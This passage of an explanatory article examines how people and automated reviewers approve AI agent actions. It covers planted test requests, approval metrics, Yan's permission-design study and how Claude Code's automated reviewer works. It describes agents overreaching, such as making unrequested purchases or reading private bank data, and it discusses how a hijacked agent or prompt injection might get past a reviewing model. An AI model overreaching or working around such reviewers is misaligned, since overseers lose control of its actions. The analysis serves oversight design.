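Making the test a separate request avoids a problem with Anthropic's method, which replaced the text of a genuine prompt for its 1,053 testers. That was fine in a prepared environment, but in a live product the harness would have an answer about a command that doesn't exist and none about the real one. If it ran the real command anyway, the test would create a mismatch between what the user approved and what ran.

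### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have long used planted tests. Their X-ray machines can project pre-recorded images of guns, bombs and knives onto images of passengers' bags to test whether security officers spot them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that people detect fewer threats when threats are rare because they become less inclined to report one. The planted images make threats appear more often and give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. At many airports, EU rules require a screener who misses too many images to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

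Screeners in the airport study caught 88% of the fictional threats, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands. Bags and shell commands are too different to compare directly, but the contrast is encouraging. Screeners have training, regular feedback and a personal reason to care about their scores, and they seem able to stay alert to something that almost never happens.

Some of the 88% may come from screeners recognising the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and the screeners judged about 34% unrealistic in some way. A gun might pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in trays and 8% of those projected onto bags. A screener who learns to look for these flaws can score well and still miss a real bomb. A planted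 approval request could be just as easy to recognise if it was unrelated to the user's task or named a project the user had never heard of.

Test results can depend on who runs the tests. *GAO's Aviation Security* (2016), a review by the US government's audit office, examined a separate programme in which people tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and several airports had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. GAO also found that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no results from the fictional images in 2013. A team that tests its own approvals could easily make both mistakes, by warning colleagues informally and skipping tests in busy months.

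The Transportation Security Administration, which runs US checkpoints, later analysed several months of image results and concluded that the images kept screeners vigilant. They were little help in designing training, it found, because they appeared at random. A team testing approval prompts can randomise the timing but choose the content deliberately, with equal numbers of wrong recipients, excessive attachments and hidden side effects. The team will then see from the misses which kind of request people need help with.

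At the ledger's median of 33 seconds per decision, answering 20 planted requests takes about 11 minutes. Lost trust could be a much bigger problem than lost time. A user who sees a fake request to delete a database may lose confidence in an agent that never asked to delete anything, or may start revoking credentials before the explanation appears. After enough tests, people might also dismiss a real attack as another test.

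An employer can reduce these risks by announcing the programme but not the dates, and by using the results to fix prompts instead of punishing people. A company that makes a consumer product has a weaker justification for deceiving its users and should probably ask them to opt in. Nobody seems to have measured how planted requests affect trust in agents, so a team should plant only a few at first.

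### How many tests are enough?

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If a team catches 10 of 20 planted requests, its measured rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70%. If it then redesigns the prompt and catches 14 of 20 the next month, the apparent gain is 20 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 10-point loss to a 50-point gain. Even a team that catches all 20 could still be missing about one in seven dangerous requests.

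Around 100 tests would narrow the range for a 50% catch rate to 40–60%, and around 400 would narrow it to 45–55%. Anthropic's study was large enough that its 13.6% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

Few people will ever see 100 tests, so catch rates are better for comparing interfaces than for ranking colleagues. A team can combine several months of results if the prompts and the mix of tests stay the same. It should also spread the tests across its members, because in a team of ten, 100 tests of the same two people are poor evidence about the other eight.

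The legitimate approval rate is easier to estimate because acceptable requests are plentiful. An evaluator can draw 200 ordinary requests at random, decide which were acceptable without seeing the reviewers' decisions, and count how many of the acceptable ones the reviewers approved.

### Seven indirect indicators

Other indicators take less effort than planted tests, and some come from the logs. Experiments support a few of them, but research has not yet shown that improving any of them prevents harm in real use.

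**Decision time** can reveal approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the prompt. AWS recommends logging notification and response times, but the reviewer may have been away in between, so the harness should count only the time the prompt was on the screen. Short times are more informative than long ones, because nobody can read 60 words in one second, but someone who takes a minute may be distracted. In the four-interface study, people took longest with the log but judged requests better with the ledger. Reviewers can meet a minimum time by waiting, and a product can raise its average by disabling the button for five seconds.

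**Comprehension questions** test whether the reviewer knows what the action will do. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON, proposes having people type a prediction of the action before they approve it. Software would compare the prediction with what the agent does, not with the agent's description. Sabri's planned tests include changed parameters, omitted side effects and misleading summaries. Sabri also plans to test whether a compromised agent could exploit the check if it wrote the questions itself.

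Across the four interfaces, unsafe approvals fell as comprehension rose. Better understanding may have prevented some of those approvals, but the log and the ledger also reminded people of the original restriction, which could have reduced unsafe approvals even without better understanding. Reviewers can pass a comprehension question without understanding the request by copying the answer from the prompt. They can also understand that a file contains raw invoice rows and still forget that the auditor wasn't supposed to get them. Asking about a small sample of requests is best, because reviewers would soon click through a question on every prompt without thinking.

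Measuring **confidence calibration** identifies overconfident reviewers. After a decision, the harness prompts the reviewer to rate their confidence that it was right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong.

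In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the average score was 0.210 with the conventional prompt and 0.143 with the ledger, where lower is better. Most of the improvement probably came from participants being right more often. If they had all stated their group's average accuracy as their confidence in every answer, the scores would have been about 0.217 and 0.155. The actual scores were only slightly better, so participants were only slightly able to tell which of their own answers were doubtful. Stating one's average accuracy every time is also the easiest way to game the measure.

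Asking people whether they feel in control does not measure the quality of their approvals. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control under all three permission designs, although one design blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than another.

**Decline over a session** can reveal fatigue or habituation. Of the seven measures, it has the closest link to harm, because Anthropic measured the fall from 17% to 5% with planted commands. A single team will struggle to reproduce that, because it would need about 100 tests early in sessions and another 100 late in them to distinguish a fall of that size from chance. Faster approvals towards the end are easier to detect but harder to interpret, since people also speed up as they get to know a project. If the measure resets with each session, users can improve their results by restarting the agent without taking a break.

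**The share of actions run under standing permissions** measures how much of the agent's work no longer reaches a person for approval. The denominator should include only actions with side effects, because thousands of harmless file reads would otherwise dominate the result. The breadth of the rules also matters. AWS advises limiting each one to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and never approving a whole type of operation. A team can lower its share by removing useful rules, but this may achieve little if it brings back prompts that everyone clicks through. Among the participants in Yan's study who set standing rules, 15 overreach actions ran automatically, while 133 ran after someone approved them at a prompt.

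**Mismatches between approved and executed calls** point to faults in the harness. A count of zero is reassuring only if the harness checks the right things, since Wang's signed record still let through most of the commits that a hook had widened. A team can also reach zero by approving broader patterns. Wang's experiment did not establish how much damage the blocked calls would have done.

**Intent records without outcomes** are log entries for actions that may or may not have happened. Their count measures the reliability of the harness, and a reviewer who approves everything does not affect it. Xu's trials support the methods for resolving unknown outcomes more than they support the count itself. A developer can reduce the count to zero by having the harness write "failed" for every unfinished action, which is worse than leaving the outcome blank.

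### One team's monthly review

In an invented example, a team of ten people uses agents at work, and in November the agents propose 5,000 actions with side effects. Standing permissions cover 3,000 of them. The other 2,000 produce prompts, and the team approves 1,940, or 97%. A colleague from another department also plants 40 unsafe requests and checks the team's answers to 200 acceptable ones.

| Indicator | November | How to read it |
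|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 18 of 40 planted requests (45%) | The true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 60%. Find out which kinds of request people missed. |
| Legitimate approval rate | 194 of 200 checked requests (97%) | People rarely refuse good requests. With the row above, this gives a d' of about 2.0. If both rates fall next month, people may only have become more suspicious. |
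| Catches early and late in a session | 13 of 20 early, 9 of 20 late | This could be fatigue or chance. Add December's results before changing anything. |
| Approvals within two seconds | 620 of 1,940 (32%) | Look for payments, messages and deletions among them. Remove prompts for routine actions that nobody needs to read. |
| Comprehension and confidence | 34 of 50 answers correct (68%), average confidence 85% | People understand less than they think. Rewrite the prompts they misread. |
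| Actions under standing permissions | 3,000 of 5,000 (60%), including 45 deletions | The total may be fine. Find the rule that allowed the deletions and narrow it. |
| Mismatches between approved and executed calls | 2 of 4,940 | Investigate both. Even a zero would not rule out hidden side effects. |
| Intent records without outcomes | 4, of which 1 is still unresolved | Check the outside service, and do not let the agent retry until someone knows what happened. |

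## Which actions should a person approve, and which should a rule or a model decide?

A team that approves a third of its prompts within two seconds can probably remove some of them safely, but it has to decide which. AWS recommends pausing an agent only where human judgement would change the outcome. In its baseline, the agent reads without approval, one reviewer approves low-risk changes, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. This is a useful start, but actions of the same type can have very different consequences. For example, a deletion could move a duplicate file to the trash or erase the only copy of a tax record.

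### Sorting actions by consequence

How serious a mistake is depends on whether someone can reverse it, how much harm it does and whom it affects. A user can more easily accept a small risk to their own calendar than to that of a colleague who never chose to use the agent.

A prompt can help when the user knows something relevant that the system doesn't. For example, a user may know that an old timesheet is evidence in a pay dispute, so asking before deleting it could save it. But nothing the user knows would make it sensible to email their passwords to a stranger, so a prompt would only give them a chance to approve it by mistake.

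The value of a prompt can be written as a simple calculation, where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the person notices, and H is the cost of the mistake:

Average loss the prompt prevents = p × c × H

Average loss that remains = p × (1 − c) × H

Suppose 4% of taxi bookings are wrong, a wrong booking costs $35, and the user notices half of them. A prompt then saves 70 cents per booking on average, which is worth a few seconds of reading. If the same chances apply to a database change that could cost $50,000, the prompt saves $1,000 on average but leaves another $1,000 of expected loss, so the company would also need a backup, a narrower permission or a rule against the change.

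Yan's study of permission designs used a simulated day in which an agent helps someone prepare for a trip. Six of its actions could be sorted like this:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Likely harm from a mistake | What the user may know | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox for trip confirmations | No change to undo | Small, and the task requires it | Nothing more is needed | Run |
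| Correct the time of a calendar event | Yes, in seconds | Small | Little | Run |
| Message a roommate about the trip | No | Small if the recipient is right | The user has already asked for this message | Run |
| Book a $35 airport ride for 6 am | Perhaps, for a fee | $35 or a missed flight | Whether the time still suits them | Ask |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | No | Possibly serious, and the employer may need it too | Whether anyone still needs it | Ask |
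| Read recent bank transactions | No | Exposure of private data | Nothing that makes it necessary for the trip | Never during this task |

AWS's baseline would put the message to the roommate in its strictest group because it goes to someone other than the user. Here the agent can send it without asking, because the user requested it and chose the recipient. If the agent decides on its own to message someone, it should ask first. The ban on reading bank transactions also depends on the task, since a user who wants help with a budget would need to lift it.

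Sometimes changing the action is better than asking a person to approve it. If the agent moves the timesheet to a recoverable trash folder, it may not need to interrupt anyone. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. If an action needs approval and nobody answers in time, AWS recommends blocking it in most cases.

AWS also advises adjusting the decision to the circumstances, such as how often the agent has made similar requests, the time of day and any recent anomalies. One airport ride may be fine, but a tenth in an hour should not be approved on the same basis. AWS wants fixed rules to determine the final risk level of a request, because hostile text could cause a model to classify it as harmless. A model can still suggest a risk level for those rules to check. However, fixed rules can't tell whether the user still needs a file that the agent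 is about to delete.

### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan compared three ways of dividing approval decisions between people, rules and a model. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Yan preregistered the planned measures and analyses before recruiting participants on 4 and 5 August 2026.

Every participant supervised the same 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand; it allowed eight and sent the other ten to the participant. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

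| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Average prompts | Average time, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automated review with escalation | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which people saw them, Yan found that user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving actions one by one (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three designs, so the groups that blocked more overreach did not do so simply by refusing everything.

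The 53.9% for automated review reflects people's decisions more than the model's. The model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it escalated, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions, including the airport ride. Fewer prompts didn't make this group more careful, since people who saw all 18 actions approved less of the overreach, 40%. But the session took only about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to develop.

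### Why user-written rules blocked less

Most of the rules didn't settle anything in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Across the 35 people in this group, the simulated agent attempted 245 overreach actions:

- "Never" rules blocked 31.
- "Allow" rules let 15 run automatically.
- "Ask" rules sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133 and refused 66.

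Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, people had approved 133 at a prompt. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, a much higher rate than in either of the other groups. If they had approved it at the 40% rate of the people who saw every action, this design would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, almost the same share as when people were asked about every action. The protection was therefore weaker mainly because of how people answered the prompts, not because of the "allow" rules.

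Yan's study can't show why this group approved more. Some people may have felt that writing rules had already protected them, but no one asked them. The rules were also coarse. A "never" rule for sending information would have blocked the public post about the trip, but also the dinner reply the user wanted, so "ask" was a reasonable choice for people who didn't know what the agent would propose.

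That can't fully explain the choices about private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without affecting any required action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and 10 chose "never". Before the simulated day, participants had also answered questions about similar actions. When an "ask" rule later produced a prompt for an action they had answered "never" to, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but an "ask" rule did not enforce their earlier answers.

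Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never". A permission screen could show examples of the prompts a rule would produce, so users know how many decisions they are postponing. Users may also find it easier to commit to narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one colleague while keeping prompts for new recipients. Yan didn't test either idea.

The groups were not fully randomised. Yan first assigned people at random but later recruited more only for the rules group, which had been smaller than the others. The later recruits didn't create the result, because in the initial sample, with 16 people in the rules group, the rules still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approving every action and 19.0 points less than automated review. But the day was simulated, nobody's money was at stake, and overreach made up more than a third of the actions, so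 the blocking rates may differ considerably in real use.

### How Claude Code's automated reviewer decides

Claude Code's auto mode gives a model much more authority than Yan's second design did, because the model can block an action without asking anyone. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user's rules settle many requests first. Read-only actions and edits in the working folder usually run without review, and most of the remaining requests go to the model.

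The March version of the reviewer worked in two stages. The first stage answered only yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged a request, the second stage reasoned about it before deciding. Anthropic measured the trade-off on ordinary tool calls and on 52 real cases of overreach:

| Version | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
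| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed nearly all the unnecessary blocks but let through more than twice as much overreach. That trade-off is reasonable for everyday programming, but an organisation with more to lose might prefer the stricter version. The 17% figure comes from a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removes the results so that instructions hidden in a web page or file can't reach the reviewer directly. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

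Anthropic also varied what the reviewer saw. The reviewer did worse on the overreach test when the explanations and results were included. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested, so even an automated reviewer needs some statement of what the user wants.

By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as deleting data in bulk from cloud storage, changing live production systems, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It lets the agent delete jobs the agent itself created earlier in the session. The deletion rules sort actions by consequence, since deleting the agent's own job is much less likely to hurt anyone else.

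A user can clear many of these blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but the permission has to be specific. A force push can overwrite a project's shared history, and "You can force-push" isn't enough to authorise one because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers only one action.

The reviewer also treats instructions such as "don't push" as a reason to block. But it reads these instructions from the conversation at each check, so compaction can remove them. Summer Yue said this happened to her instructions. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

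Anthropic designed the auto mode reviewer never to approve sending the user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add similar prohibitions of their own.

After the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to approval prompts. When the user approves the prompted action, the reviewer takes over again. Users can't change either threshold. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

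This fallback stops an agent from trying indefinitely to get past the reviewer. But the person then gets a request from a session in which the reviewer has repeatedly rejected actions, possibly after hours without a prompt. They may read it carefully because prompts are rare, or they may approve it to get the agent moving again. Anthropic's August article doesn't report how often people approve these requests.

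### What the flagged sessions show

In the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was less common with the reviewer (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). The grading model scored the harm's severity separately from how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic found the gap at every severity level it tested.

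The reviewer may well have prevented some of this harm, but the two groups could differ for other reasons. Automated review was still a preview that users had to turn on, and it didn't become generally available until 10 July, so the people who tried it early may have had different habits or projects. They might have chosen it for routine work, which would make it look safer, or for long and risky tasks, which would make it look worse.

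The gap could also have arisen because the systems flagged more harmless sessions in automated mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm, and the systems flagged all 63 in each mode. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in automated mode. This could happen if a blocked action was itself a reason to flag a session. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or why.

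It also doesn't report whether people clicked "approve" before the harmful actions in the manual sessions. Some of those actions may have run under broad standing permissions such as `python *`, which auto mode suspends. In that case, part of the reviewer's advantage would come from suspending those permissions, and users could get the same benefit by deleting them.

In outside tests, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded with the reviewer on, and about 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Because so few succeeded without the reviewer, the first result is better evidence about the models than about the reviewer. Outside tests also found, according to Yan, that automated permission systems missed some overreach when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

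### How far the default has spread

Automated review went from an option to the usual default in about six months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a preview for one type of business plan. It became the default on most individual and team plans in August, and on 28 September Anthropic extended that default to interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, on every plan and provider.

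The change then reached products for people who don't write software. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that, from the following week, new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use automated review by default. Anthropic also lists "Automatically approve" as the default for the Cowork side panel of its Chrome extension, which lets Claude act on web pages. In that panel, Claude still asks before some sensitive actions, such as downloading a file.

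Since 4 November, Claude Code's guided setup for new hosted agents has also selected automated review by default. The developer can instead let the tools run without asking.

The default has exceptions. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law start in manual mode, as do scripted runs in current versions if nobody has chosen a mode. Administrators can turn automated review off, and users can keep manual approval as their personal default. Even when the reviewer is on, users still see prompts for actions covered by their own "ask" rules and for connector tools that their organisation has set to "ask".

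### Can a model stand in for the user?

Wang and colleagues argue that people must remain the final authority because only users can say what they intend. They also point out that none of the 21 products in their April survey relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. The spread of automated review weakens this second argument. Claude Code still combines its reviewer with rules and a fallback to prompts, but in a default session the model now decides most of the requests that the rules leave open.

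Wang and colleagues' argument about missing information is stronger, because even a more capable model can't recover a decision the user never expressed. They cite research in which letting agents ask clarifying questions improved success on underspecified tasks by up to 74%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the reviewer took this as permission for a force push.

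Users can express their intent without approving each command, by writing a more precise request, setting a rule or answering a question before the agent starts. Wang and colleagues favour early questions because people are still thinking about the task then. They would let models draft rules and predict what users would approve, as long as a person makes the final decision. One system they cite predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That would be useful for a first draft, but about 15 of every 100 decisions would be wrong if nobody checked them.

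Yan's results complicate the idea that users are the best authority on what they want. When someone says they would never allow an action and then approves it ten minutes later, it isn't obvious which answer to follow. A careful approval should probably replace the earlier answer, but if the approval was a reflex, enforcing the earlier answer would serve the user better. A model would have trouble telling a careful approval from a reflexive one.

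Wang and colleagues also object that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that reviews its actions. Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding tool results from the reviewing model, but that model still reads commands written by an agent that may have been hijacked. A rule that confines the agent to one folder applies however persuasive the attacker is, but it also applies when the user has a good reason to make an exception.

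The main argument for automated review is that people often miss dangerous commands. In Anthropic's controlled study, testers missed about 86% of them, while the automated reviewer missed 11%. Agents may attempt more dangerous actions when they run for hours without interruption. But if the study's miss rates hold in real projects, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before the automated reviewer let through as many as people would.

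The remaining 11%, to which Willison objected, could matter more than it seems to, because one reviewer serves many users. An attacker who finds a reliable way past it could use that method repeatedly, whereas different people tend to miss different things. Willison also doubts that any version of the reviewer could recognise a malicious program behind an ordinary setup command. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage regardless of who or what approves an action.

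Anthropic doesn't recommend automated review for everything. In March, it wrote that switching to automated review was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. It later advised people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

A team can follow that advice while leaving the reviewer on for other work. For example, an "ask" rule for `git push` makes Claude Code prompt before it uploads code. But like a deny rule, an "ask" rule can miss an action that a script performs. For changes that could do serious damage, the team can withhold production credentials from the agent and have a person make them.
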